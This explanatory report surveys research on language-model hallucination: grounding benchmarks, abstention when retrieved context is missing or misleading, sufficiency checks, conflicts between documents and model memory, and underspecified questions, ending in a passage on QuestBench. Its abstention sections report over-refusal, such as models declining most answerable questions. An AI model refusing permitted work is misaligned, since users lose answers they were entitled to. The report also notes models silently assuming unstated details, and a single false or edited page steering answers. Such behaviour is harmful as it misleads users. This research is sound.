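GPT-4.1's rate of 11.9% is not directly comparable to its 54% failure rate on FACTS Grounding, because the tests differ in their tasks, documents and judges, and FACTS Grounding also counts evasive replies as failures. A model's hallucination rate means little without the task and the grading rule.

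Both leaderboards test for statements in a summary that the source doesn't support, and neither is designed to catch important omissions. For example, a company might report that its profit rose 20%, mostly because it sold a building. A summary that mentions only the 20% rise would count as fully faithful, but it would mislead an investor who relied on it.

### Whether extra reasoning helps

Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer. This could help them check claims against the source, or give them more chances to depart from it. The results are mixed, but reasoning models did worse in the following two comparisons. Vectara found that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model. On FACTS Grounding, the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini scored 36% and 29%, below the 46% of GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before it answers.

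Other reasoning models do much better. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, both reasoning models, were among the top models on FACTS Grounding in December 2025. GPT-5 is also one of the benchmark's judges, and models tend to score their own output higher, although the second judge limits this effect. On the FaithJudge leaderboard, a later version of DeepSeek-R1 had a hallucination rate of 9.8%, well below GPT-4o's.

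None of these comparisons tests the same model with reasoning on and off. R1 and V3 come closest, but their training differed in more than the amount of reasoning. The evidence therefore suggests that reasoning doesn't guarantee faithfulness, and that some ways of training models to reason may make them less faithful. It doesn't show that turning reasoning off will reduce unsupported claims. Reasoning is also most likely to help with calculations and long chains of evidence, which FACTS Grounding excludes.

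## Prompts with partial, misleading or conflicting information

Many prompts contain only part of the information needed to answer them. A user might paste in a filing for the wrong year, or a search might return pages that mention the right company but not the requested figure. Models often answer such prompts when they should abstain, because related text seems to make them more willing to answer even when it doesn't help.

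Joren and colleagues saw this in models from 2024. They asked questions with and without retrieved text and counted how often each model abstained.

| Share of questions on which the model abstained | No documents | Retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Some of this drop is desirable, since the retrieved text did answer some of the questions. But when the text didn't contain enough information, the models tended to answer wrongly more often than they abstained, especially on questions that take several steps.

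### Right answers from insufficient text

The same models also answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the text was insufficient. Joren and colleagues think this is mainly because the models had learned the answers in training, but some correct answers remained after the researchers excluded the questions a model could answer closed-book.

Examples show several ways a model can answer correctly when the text lacks enough information. Some questions have few possible answers, so a guess on whether the United States will have a total eclipse this year is right about half the time. In other cases the text supplies one fact and the model remembers the next. One question asks which role an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* had played in a television series. The text names the film's actresses but not their television roles, so a model that remembers the roles can answer. Models also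 sometimes guess the right meaning of an ambiguous question, and some of the "insufficient" labels are wrong.

A system that refused whenever the text was insufficient would lose all these correct answers. At the top of the range, 62% of the answers are right and at most 38% are wrong, so refusing loses at least 1.6 correct answers for every error it prevents. At the bottom, it may lose only about half a correct answer per error. Whether refusing is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does. A correct guess is also less useful to an auditor, who needs a source for the figure, than to someone who needs only the figure.

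### Whether newer models abstain more reliably

Newer models are much better at noticing when something is plainly missing. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* describes a test that removed the images from a set of questions about charts. The older o3 answered confidently 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

Models still struggle with less obvious gaps. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) took questions that leading models could answer from the supplied text, then altered the question or the text in 176 ways. Some changes removed a needed fact, gave two different revenue figures, or asked about a company's nonexistent "Mars division". The model had to answer if the change was harmless, and otherwise refuse and give the right reason. With one document, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, correctly refused and gave the right reason in 73.0% of the cases that called for refusal.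 With several documents, DeepSeek-R1 did best at 47.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 36.1%. A refusal for the wrong reason counted as a failure, so these figures understate how often the models refused.

Models that refuse when they should can also refuse many questions they could answer. GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made on single documents, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found a similar trade-off. Claude Sonnet 4 detected every contradiction in the test and abstained, while many other models relied on one source without checking it against the rest. But Claude Sonnet 4 also abstained on 25.9% of the questions it had enough information to answer, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test is small, apparently with 54 of these answerable questions in each of two languages.

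Open-weight models vary even more. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) tested models with questions about people and things that did not appear in the supplied documents. With 128,000 tokens of documents, Granite-4-Tiny made up answers to 96.3% of them. More text did not always raise the rate. Qwen3-Next-80B made up answers to 40.9% of these questions at 32,000 tokens, 9.6% at 128,000 and 15.2% at 200,000.

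The most recent evidence comes from *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), which gave eight models, including Claude Fable 5.1, multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the researchers replaced the correct option with another wrong one, abstention rose by only 5 points on average. The increase was clearly more than chance for just two models, Fable 5.1 (10.8 points) and ChatGPT Astra (11.1 points). Astra abstained on 63.0% of the questions even when the correct option was present. The test removes an answer option rather than a document, so it is only indirect evidence about partial context. It suggests that how often a current model abstains still depends more on the model than on whether a correct answer is available.

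None of these studies repeats the 2024 comparison on late-2026 models. *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025) says that language models in general make up answers when the context is insufficient, but it tested only Gemini 1.5 Pro. The safest conclusion is that the problem has shrunk more in some models than in others, so a company has to test the model it uses.

### Withholding the least reliable answers

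Instead of refusing whenever the text is insufficient, Joren and colleagues use sufficiency as one of two warning signs. Their method has four steps:

1. The model answers and estimates how likely it is to be right. Joren and colleagues had open models produce 20 answers to each question and then judge five times whether the answer was correct. That many calls would be expensive with commercial models, so they asked those for their two likeliest answers, with a probability for each, and kept the likelier one.
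2. A smaller model labels the text as sufficient or insufficient. It reads 1,600 tokens at a time, and the whole text counts as sufficient if any one of these pieces does.
3. A logistic regression, fitted to questions with known answers, combines the confidence and the label into an estimated probability that the answer is wrong.
4. The developer sets a threshold, and the system withholds any answer whose estimated probability of being wrong is above it.

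The regression has the form

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *b* × confidence + *c* × sufficient))

where "sufficient" is 1 or 0 and the fitting procedure chooses *a*, *b* and *c*. The next table uses invented values (*a* = 2, *b* = −4, *c* = −1.5) and a threshold of 20%.

| Model's confidence | Supplied text | Estimated chance of error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Insufficient | 14% | Answer |
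| 0.80 | Insufficient | 23% | Withhold |
| 0.80 | Sufficient | 6% | Answer |
| 0.50 | Sufficient | 18% | Answer |
| 0.50 | Insufficient | 50% | Withhold |

When the text is insufficient, the system still answers if the model's confidence is very high, which preserves many of the answers the model learned in training. A bank could lower the threshold and a brainstorming tool could raise it without retraining the model.

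Joren and colleagues report that, among the questions the system answered, the method raised the share answered correctly by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. The largest gain, over 10%, was for Gemma 27B on HotpotQA when the system answered only the questions it rated safest. The same model gained nothing on Musique, where it got only 18.4% of questions right. The regression gave the sufficiency label a weight of zero there, so the method was identical to using confidence alone.

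Both signals have weaknesses. If a question needs one fact from page 2 and another from page 9, no 1,600-token piece contains both, and the labeller may mark a complete document as insufficient. Confidence is a poor signal when a model is nearly always certain, because a threshold can't separate answers that have the same score. Muhamed and colleagues found that more than 73% of predictions had the maximum confidence, although accuracy was only 40–69%.

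Joren and colleagues also tried training models to abstain by replacing some answers in the training examples with "I don't know". In many cases, the trained models gave more correct answers, but they still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. Mistral 3 sometimes abstained more but gave fewer correct answers.

### Asking what is missing

In *Knowing What's Missing*, Jain and Garimella (2025) argue that simply asking a model whether a text contains enough information to answer a question works for simple facts but often fails when the answer has to be inferred. Even for a simple fact, the verdict can vary between runs. One of their texts reports that Metallica's earnings rose to $43.1 million in 2004 thanks to a tour. When they asked whether this was enough to tell how much the band earned from the tour, a model said yes in one run and no in another.

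In a method called identify-then-verify, a small model generates five statements of what information is missing from a text, with some randomness between attempts. Software converts the statements into numerical representations of their meaning and picks the one most similar to the rest. A stronger model, GPT-4o, then searches the text for the supposedly missing information. If it finds the information, the text counts as sufficient, and otherwise as insufficient.

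Jain and Garimella compared this with Joren and colleagues' labelling prompt, also run on GPT-4o. They used questions that GPT-4o could not answer from memory.

| Correct sufficiency labels | Joren prompt | Identify-then-verify | With a stricter check |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 84.0% | 85.2% | not reported |
| MuSiQue, full set | 59.5% | 72.1% | not reported |
| Questions on BBC articles | 63.9% | 78.8% | not reported |
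| SQuAD v2 | 82.9% | 69.5% | 84.1% |
| FaithEval | 78.1% | 57.6% | 90.2% |

The method did much better than the older method on long chains of facts and on open questions, but much worse on SQuAD v2 and FaithEval. Those two sets require an explicit answer in the text, while the default check accepts reasonable inferences. For example, if an article says that a chief executive will step down "next year" and the question asks when, the default check accepts the text, but the answer key requires a precise date. When Jain and Garimella told the checking model to reject inferences, the method overtook the older one on both sets. They made that change after seeing the errors, whereas a company would have to choose how strict to be before knowing how well it works.

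Identify-then-verify judges the text but doesn't decide whether to answer, so the two methods could be combined by using its label in place of the one in the regression. Jain and Garimella did not test that combination. Identify-then-verify takes six model calls instead of one, but it also produces a statement of what is missing, which the system can show to the user or turn into a new search.

The Joren prompt scored 59.5% to 84.0% on the sets in the table, also well below the 93% it reached in the original test with a different model.

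### True statements about the wrong year or place

Accurate text in a prompt can still lead a model to a wrong answer. California's minimum wage was $9 an hour on 1 January 2015 and $10 a year later. If the question is about 2015 but the prompt contains only the 2016 figure, the model may answer $10.

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MISLEADQA*, built 959 multiple-choice questions to measure this. Each question specifies a target, such as a state and a date, and comes with three statements. For the California question, they would look like this:

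| Type of context | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gold (G) | True, and about the target | In 2015 the minimum wage was $9 |
| Out of scope (S) | True, but about another time, place or entity | In 2016 it was $10 |
| False (F) | About the target, but untrue | In 2015 it was $10 |

S and F support the same wrong answer, which Wang and colleagues call the lure, so they can compare whether a model picks it under each condition on the same question. Each question also has two other wrong options and a fifth option saying that there is insufficient information. The researchers tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. To isolate the effect of the context, they looked at the questions each model had answered correctly without context.

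When the prompt contained only the out-of-scope statement, which gave a figure for the wrong year, the models switched to the lure on 29.3% of these questions, kept the right answer on 56.8% and abstained on 12.2%. OLMo-2-13B raised the average with a lure rate of 72.8%, while the other five models averaged 20.6%. Adding the correct statement, with the right year's figure, reduced the overall lure rate to 0.9%.

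In a separate test on 200 of the questions, models recognised only 62.4% of the out-of-scope statements as not applying, although each statement names its year, place or subject. Even on items where they had recognised the mismatch, models chose the lure 20.3% of the time when answering the questions in separate requests.

These models are small, and the researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning in those that offered it. In *EconCausal*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models, some much larger, on a related problem. They gave each model a finding from one economic study and asked what another study had found in a different setting. For example, they might tell a model that higher subsidies increased insurance take-up in a field experiment in Jiangxi, China, then ask whether subsidies had the same effect on a health insurance exchange in the United States.

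The two studies agreed in 70% of the 415 pairs, so copying the given finding usually produced the right answer. When they disagreed, average accuracy was 44.3%, about 11.5 points lower than without the example, even though the example was a true study from another market. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 80.6% of these cases right, compared with 66.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 47.6% for GPT-5.2. Stronger models can evidently avoid this error more often, but being recent was not enough. An analyst who pastes in a study of German shoppers and asks about Brazilian ones runs the same risk.

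### False passages

False statements do more harm. With only the false statement in the prompt, the models tested by Wang and colleagues chose the wrong answer it supported on 75.4% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. Adding the correct statement lowered that rate to 21.0% overall, but it was 3.9% when the correct statement came first and 38.1% when the false one did. Both statements came after the question, so the first was also the closest to it, and the test can't show whether being first or being close to the question mattered. Either way, a system that lists its search results by rank may do harm by putting a wrong page at the top.

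Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, compared false passages with missing ones. He tested three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on questions from two standard sets, each with five passage slots filled in four ways:

- **Supportive:** every slot held a passage with the answer.
- **Degraded:** three slots held such passages and two held related passages without the answer.
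- **Missing:** all five passages were related to the question, but none had the answer.
- **Misleading:** one passage gave a wrong answer, and the other four gave none.

Software created the misleading passages by replacing the right answer with a plausible wrong one. In a passage about who sang a song, for example, it changed "Tami Lynn" to "Anne Archer" and left the rest of the text unchanged.

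When told to abstain if the context was insufficient, the models answered at most 1% of questions when the evidence was missing. When given a misleading passage, they answered an average of 41.6%, and 63% of those answers repeated the name planted in the passage. Setiawan tried five approaches.

| Approach | Answered with a misleading passage | Answered with supportive passages |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 58.2% | 91.7% |
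| Told to abstain if the context is insufficient | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Told to reason about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Abstains if the answer conflicts with the model's memory | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Abstains if a passage contradicts the model's memory | 14.0% | 54.7% |

With supportive passages, the instruction to abstain led the models to withhold 378 answers, 45.8% of which had been correct. Extra reasoning about whether a passage was sufficient changed little, since a passage can contain enough information to answer the question and still be wrong.

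The last two approaches ask the model the question again without passages. One compares the two answers, and the other uses a separate model to check whether any passage contradicts the answer from memory. Both caught many more misleading passages, but they also discarded 49.8% and 31.0% of the questions that the models had answered correctly from supportive passages under the plain instruction to abstain. Neither check helps if the model's memory contains the same error as the passage.

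Setiawan's test may be too strict. Without passages, the models answered only 12% of these questions correctly, so for most questions they had no reason, from the prompt or from memory, to doubt the passage. They were also told to use only the supplied context. A model that answered "Anne Archer" was following that instruction, but Setiawan counts every answer to a misleading passage as a failure. Wang and colleagues treat the same behaviour as correct when a model is told to follow the context. The remedy is probably a second, independent source, because rewording the prompt cannot reveal an error that nothing else contradicts.

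### What "answer only from the context" changes

Wang and colleagues tested such an instruction. They told the models to answer only from context that applies to the question, not to correct that context from outside knowledge, and to abstain if applicable context was missing or contradictory. The next table shows how often the models gave the response the instruction called for.

| Context supplied | Response called for | Without the instruction | With it |
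|---|---|---|---|
| Out of scope | Abstain | 12.2% | 77.9% |
| False | Repeat the false answer | 75.4% | 69.4% |
| Gold | Correct answer | 98.7% | 91.3% |
| Gold and out of scope | Correct answer | 98.8% | 93.8% |
| Gold and false | Abstain | 1.7% | 44.5% |

Abstention on out-of-scope context rose from 12% to 78%, and the lure rate fell from 29.3% to 15.1%. But when the prompt stated the right answer, the share of correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.3%.

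The instruction also suppressed correct answers from memory, which fell from 56.8% to 7.0% when the context was out of scope. The instruction requires this, but under the scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues it improves the score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 3.1 points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 76%. This calculation favours answering from memory, because it uses only questions the models had already answered correctly without context. On questions about a company's internal figures, the instruction would remove few correct answers.

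An instruction to abstain is easier to follow when the prompt contains no source text. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), GPT-4o answered all 100 questions that had no supporting evidence. When told to abstain, it declined all 100, while the older GPT-3.5-turbo declined 62. A model that refused everything would also score 100, so the test doesn't show whether a model can tell good evidence from bad.

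### Instructions do not erase memory

An instruction can change what a model writes, but it does not erase what the model learned in training from its weights. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010, putting this instruction in the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions), the user's message, or both. They asked it to forecast US economic growth for each quarter from 1990 to 2023 and checked whether it correctly placed growth above or below 2.5%.

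| Where the instruction appeared | Accuracy, 1990–2010 | Accuracy, 2011–2023 | Quarters declined, 2011–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 97.6% | 98.0% | 1 of 51 |
| User's message only | 98.8% | 66.7% | 32 of 50 |
| Both | 97.6% | 69.2% | 38 of 51 |

When the instruction was only in the system prompt, GPT-4o forecast growth as accurately after 2010 as before. Its accuracy was 40% for quarters after its training data ended in October 2023, which suggests it had memorized the earlier figures, although there were only a handful of these later quarters. When the instruction was in the user's message, the model declined to forecast most quarters after 2010 and was less accurate on the rest, so the placement of an instruction can matter a lot.

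Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that even the lower accuracy doesn't prove the model stopped using its memory. It could have the figure memorized and be imitating a less informed forecaster. The same doubt applies when a prompt tells a model to use only a document, because an answer that matches the document could have come from the document or from the model's training data.

Removing names from a document doesn't reliably stop a model from using what it remembers about the subject. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o transcripts of companies' earnings calls with the names, numbers, places and dates masked. The model still identified Apple, Meta and Microsoft every time, and about 31% of the companies in the smallest third by market value. A consultant who hides a client's name may therefore get an analysis that draws on what the model knows about that client.

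Knowledge is hardest to suppress when a question depends on it only indirectly. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) told models to act as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date. This worked for about 82.5% of direct questions, such as who was president at that date, but for only 19.2% of questions whose answers depended on a later event that the question didn't mention. For example, a model told that its knowledge ends in 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them to 2021 hadn't happened yet. Models that reason before answering did better on these questions, with DeepSeek-R1 succeeding on about 70% and o3 on 50%. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports that recall-based prompts also help, most of all on this type of question.

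To test whether a model bases its forecast only on the supplied figures and general economic principles, *Fake Date Tests* (2026) changes the stated cutoff date and keeps the rest of the prompt the same. If the model is using nothing else, the date should not change its forecast.

### When to trust a document over memory

Models recall private, recent or organisation-specific facts poorly, so a document is usually the better source for them. Readers can also check an answer against a document, but not against the model's memory. On this view, a model that overrides its source is a liability even when it is right, because nobody can predict when it will override the source.

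Documents can contain errors, which is the argument for letting a model rely on its training over the text in its prompt. The models tested by Wang and colleagues could answer correctly from memory, but a single false sentence in the prompt led them to give wrong answers. If a model always follows its context, one inaccurate page in the search results can make its answer wrong, and anyone who can edit that page can change the answer.

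When a prompt contradicts what a model learned in training, the model's response depends on the kind of conflict. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* compares earlier studies whose results seem to contradict each other. In one, models answered from memory 47% of the time when researchers had swapped a name in the text. In another, they followed the text 96% of the time when it was fluent and argued coherently for the wrong answer. Models therefore seem more likely to follow persuasive text, even when it is wrong.

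Documents are also less likely to change a model's answer in some of the cases where they are most useful. Augenstein reports that context changes a model's answer least for facts that vary over time or are in dispute. The training data contain several versions of such facts, which makes the model's memory of them unstable. A new chief executive or a revised price is this kind of fact, so a user should check that the answer reflects the document.

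How much a model should rely on the context also depends on the task. *Task Matters* (2025) found that conflicts between the context and a model's memory do little harm on tasks that need hardly any outside knowledge, such as copying a figure from the text, but a lot of harm on tasks that depend on it. Repeating the context to make a model rely on it more can help with the first kind of task and hurt with the second. The paper warns that these conflicts can also bias models that grade answers, since a grader may mark down an answer that follows the document but contradicts the grader's memory.

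When a document conflicts with a model's memory, it makes sense for a business user to choose between them by the type of fact. A company's own documents should settle what its policy is or what it reported, while the model's memory is more useful as a check on general facts. Suppose a 2016 memo gives the US federal corporate tax rate as 35%, and a user asks a model for the rate "according to our files". The model should answer 35% and add that the rate fell to 21% in 2018. If the user asks only "What tax rate should we use?", the better answer depends on the year of the calculation, which neither the memo nor the model's memory can supply.

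## Questions that leave out what the asker means

A question can leave out something only the asker knows, such as the tax year for a calculation, in two ways. An ambiguous question has more than one reading. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) gives the example "Who played Annie?", which could refer to the film of 1982, 1999 or 2014. An underspecified question is clear but lacks information needed to answer it. In an example from *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025), Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has now, which can't be answered without the starting number. *QuestBench* formally defines a problem as a set of variables, rules that link them, some known values and a target. The problem is underspecified if the rules and known values don't fix the target. In the egg example, the target is *y*, the rule is *y* = *x* − 1, and *x* is unknown.

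Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, explain why a value left out of a question is harder to notice than an ambiguity. A careful reader can find the competing readings of an ambiguous question in its wording, but the wording doesn't show that a value is missing. The asker often doesn't know what the model lacks, and the model can fill the gap with a typical value and answer confidently. In a conversation, later replies build on that value, and the mistake may surface only in the final answer, if at all.

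Not everyone uses the terms this way. Su and Cardie, for example, count a missing year as a type of ambiguity. Many business questions have both faults anyway.

### One question about sales

Suppose a sales director asks in early December 2026, "How much did sales grow last quarter?", and attaches the company's complete sales records. The company's fiscal quarters end in January, April, July and October. Its gross sales are everything it invoiced, and its net sales exclude returns and discounts.

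| USD thousands | Gross sales | Net sales |
|---|---|---|
| August–October 2026 (last fiscal quarter) | 13,200 | 11,880 |
| May–July 2026 | 12,000 | 11,000 |
| August–October 2025 | 11,000 | 10,240 |
| July–September 2026 (last calendar quarter) | 12,200 | 10,890 |
| April–June 2026 | 12,000 | 11,000 |
| July–September 2025 | 10,700 | 9,950 |

An analyst could defend any of the following answers.

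| Quarter | Sales | Compared with | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal | Gross | Same quarter a year earlier | 20.0% |
| Fiscal | Net | Previous quarter | 8.0% |
| Calendar | Net | Previous quarter | −1.0% |

The choices of quarter, sales measure and comparison period combine in eight ways, each giving a different result, from −1.0% to 20.0%. The records support all eight results, so a checker who compared any of them with the records would find nothing wrong.

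A careful reader might notice that "last quarter" and "sales" each have two meanings, but no word in the question indicates which earlier period to measure growth from. A retail analyst might compare with the previous year out of habit, because sales are seasonal, and never notice having made a choice.

Some missing details have a safe default. *Are We Asking the Right Questions?* (2025), which classifies questions about data tables, separates questions where the asker probably wants the most recent period from those where no default is safe. "Who is our chief executive?" belongs to the first group. A question about sales growth that omits the comparison period probably belongs to the second, unless the company always reports growth the same way.

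### How well models guess

Models often meet requirements that the prompt leaves out. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, tested this with 60 plausible requirements, 20 for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. A travel adviser, for example, might have to mention visas or warn about the weather. Each prompt stated ten of the requirements for its task, so the researchers could compare how often Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini met a requirement when the prompt stated it and when it didn't.

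Leaving a requirement out of the prompt cut performance on it by 22.6% on average, and by 93.1% in the worst case. But in 41.1% of cases, models still met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They reached that level most often on format requirements (70.7% of cases) and least often on requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as weather warnings (22.9%).

The guesses were also less stable. When a model changed version, performance on 5.9% of unstated requirements fell by more than 20%, almost twice the share for stated ones. GPT-4o's update from May to August 2024 made it 48% less likely to write text that readers could skim. Similarly, a company that asks for sales without specifying net or gross might get net sales for months, then get gross sales from the same prompt after an update.

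Stating everything can also reduce accuracy. As Yang and colleagues put more requirements in the prompt, up to 19 at once, accuracy on the stated ones fell by as much as 19%. They got better results by testing which requirements a model meets without being told and using the results to choose what to state. The models they tested are now old, and current ones may handle longer lists. For the sales question, stating the quarter, the measure and the comparison period takes only a few words.

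### The same information in pieces

People often supply missing details one at a time, after seeing a first answer. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects accuracy by splitting complete instructions into pieces. One complete instruction asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. (He gains 12 an hour, so the answer is five hours.) In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then reveals the other facts over later messages.

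Across 15 models and six tasks, average performance was 39% lower when the information came in pieces over separate messages. The loss was especially large when models had to turn a plain-language request into a database query, where GPT-4.1's score fell from 93.0% to 46.0%. When models received all the pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

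Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times to separate lost ability from lost consistency. They measured ability by the 90th-percentile score, roughly a good run, and inconsistency by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Ability fell by 16% while inconsistency rose by 112%, so the models could still often do the work but did it much less reliably. In conversation, the gap between a good and a bad run of the same task averaged about 50 points.

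The main cause seems to be that models proposed full answers before they had all the facts, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied too heavily on their earlier attempts. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0% when it received the complete instruction at once and 59.1% when it received it in pieces over several messages. Adding a final message that restated everything raised the lower score to 76.6%. Listing the same facts in a single fresh message gave 90.9%, so a user who has clarified a request several times may do better to start a new conversation with one complete prompt.

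The simulated user never objected to a wrong assumption. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) criticises this and attributes the failures to a mismatch between what users express and what models understand, not to a lack of ability. Rewriting the user's input to clarify the intention recovered much of the lost performance. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes training models on their own behaviour with complete prompts and concludes that training can largely close the gap. The 39% figure describes 2025 models with an unusually passive user, and newer models may do considerably better.

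### Vague questions to research agents

Research agents search for sources over many steps and write long reports with citations, so a wrong guess at the start about what the asker means can waste a lot of work. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a test of this problem called UNDERSPEC-DR. They first collected two weeks of questions from three junior researchers, who rewrote a question whenever the agent's answer fell short. In 176 pairs of first and final questions, the final version added information missing from the first.

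| What the first question lacked | Share of the 176 pairs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 45% | Period, place, population |
| Terminology | 37% | The precise technical term |
| Preferences | 33% | Criteria, comparisons, format |

The shares add up to more than 100% because 21% of the pairs lacked more than one type. The data came from only three users, all in engineering, computing or construction, so the exact percentages may not hold for other people.

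The researchers then removed the same types of detail from questions in three existing benchmarks and gave both versions to three agents. Two of the agents, DR Tulu-8B and Tongyi-DR, are fairly small models trained for this kind of research, and the third was GPT-5.4 with search tools. The next table gives scores out of 100 for how fully the answers met the requirements of the original question, on the benchmark where scores fell most.

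| Agent | Complete question | Scope removed | Terms made generic | All key details removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 79.1 | 61.5 | 56.5 | 29.4 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 61.0 | 46.6 | 44.9 | 21.5 |
| Tongyi-DR | 84.0 | 68.1 | 62.4 | 33.4 |

Not every question had a scope or a technical term to remove, so the columns cover somewhat different sets of questions. Removing all key details lowered scores by 60–65% on this benchmark, 26–53% on another and 40–45% on the third. Removing preferences lowered them less, often by too little to distinguish from chance.

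One question was about the benefits and risks of inhaling the drug tranexamic acid for bleeding after a tonsil operation. When the question left out the operation, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 83 to 42. Some of the fall in scores was unavoidable, since no reader could have inferred from the shortened question that it was about tonsils. The scores measure how well the answers matched what the asker wanted, so a lower score doesn't mean that an answer was false.

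### Whether vagueness causes hallucination

Wen and colleagues conclude that vague questions do not lead to more hallucination. They base this on citation precision, the share of cited documents that support the claims they are cited for. Removing all key details from the questions changed it from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu and from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4. Neither change was statistically significant.

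That is good evidence that the citations did not get much worse, but weaker evidence about hallucination. Citation precision doesn't count claims without a citation, and an agent might well make more of these when it lacks relevant sources. The measure also excludes Tongyi-DR, which doesn't cite sources, and any answer with no cited documents. A non-significant change of two points also doesn't rule out a real change. Precision was already poor when the question was complete, with about half of DR Tulu's citations failing to support their claims.

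The agents' searches give some reason for doubt. When questions were vaguer, the agents' search queries used fewer words from the question and more words that appeared in neither the question nor anything they had retrieved. Those words presumably came from parametric knowledge. If the agents were guessing more in their searches, they may have done so in their writing too, but Wen and colleagues did not check the uncited claims.

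An answer can also mislead even when all its citations are correct. If the sales director wanted net growth over the previous quarter and the model reports 20.0% with a link to the right rows, the director gets the wrong number even though citation precision is 100%. The model has not hallucinated, if hallucination is defined as an unsupported statement. The safest reading of UNDERSPEC-DR is that vague questions made the agents answer a different question but had no measured effect on how well their citations supported their claims.

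### Asking, assuming or answering several ways

A model that notices a gap can do better than guess silently. For the sales question, it has three reasonable options:

- **Ask:** "Do you want net or gross sales, and compared with which period?"
- **State an assumption:** "Net sales rose 8.0% from May–July to August–October. I used fiscal quarters."
- **Answer for several readings:** "Net sales rose 8.0% on the previous fiscal quarter and 16.0% on the same quarter last year."

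Asking the user what they meant is best when a wrong guess would waste a lot of work, for example before a long research task. Stating an assumption and answering immediately lets the user correct the assumption, but only if they read it. Giving a separate answer for each reading of the question works well for two readings but badly for eight.

A broad request such as "analyze sales trends" can mean too many things to list. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025) recommends asking which period and region to cover, what to compare the figures with, and what the analysis is for. Someone looking for the best products needs a different analysis from someone explaining a recent fall in sales.

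The agents in UNDERSPEC-DR mostly did none of these things. When all key details were removed, GPT-5.4 asked a question in 13–18% of cases, and the other two agents did so in at most 2%. In almost every setting, the agents most often answered without indicating that anything was missing.

Answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers without one in three of four comparisons. As Wen and colleagues suggest, agents probably stated assumptions mainly when the question was very vague, and those questions were harder to answer well anyway, so the comparisons don't show that stating assumptions is harmful.

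### Whether models know when to ask

Models are better at recognising ambiguity than at acting on it. Su and Cardie tested ten models, the newest of them GPT-4.1, on 1,000 general-knowledge questions, 575 of which were ambiguous. Most models identified about 60–80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether each question was ambiguous. But when given the questions to answer, the models almost always answered without asking for clarification. The Claude models asked most often, but on no more than about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

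The 60–80% figure overstates how well the models did, because most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous. In a live system, such a model would ask a lot of needless clarifying questions.

Su and Cardie also found that adding retrieved passages made the models ask for clarification even less often. The passages raised accuracy on ambiguous questions from about 46% to 55%, but a passage about the 1982 film can't show that the asker meant the 2014 one. A closed-context prompt may therefore make a vague question harder to notice, because the model has plenty of material to answer with.

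Models that use software tools have a similar problem. In *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models*, Treviño, Contant and colleagues (2025) removed necessary details from requests, so that "What is the weather in Pittsburgh?" became "What is the weather?". Even when the researchers asked directly whether something was missing, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised that it was in 42% of cases and GPT-4o in 18%. Letting models ask a person questions raised their success rates on these requests.

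### Whether they know what to ask

A model also has to ask for the right information. In QuestBench, each problem lacks exactly one value, and the model picks which value to ask for from a list. The best models of early 2025 chose correctly more than 90% of the time on school mathematics, but less than half the time on logic and planning problems. Identifying the missing value is evidently a separate skill from solving the complete problem. When Li, Kim and Wang looked only at problems that a model could solve once it had the missing value, the restriction made almost no difference on logic problems, and GPT-4o still chose correctly only 27% of the time.

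Huang and colleagues extended the test to problems that lack several values and used newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They write *k* for the smallest number of missing values that, once supplied, will always settle the answer. If each choice in the sales question counts as a missing value, *k* is 3.

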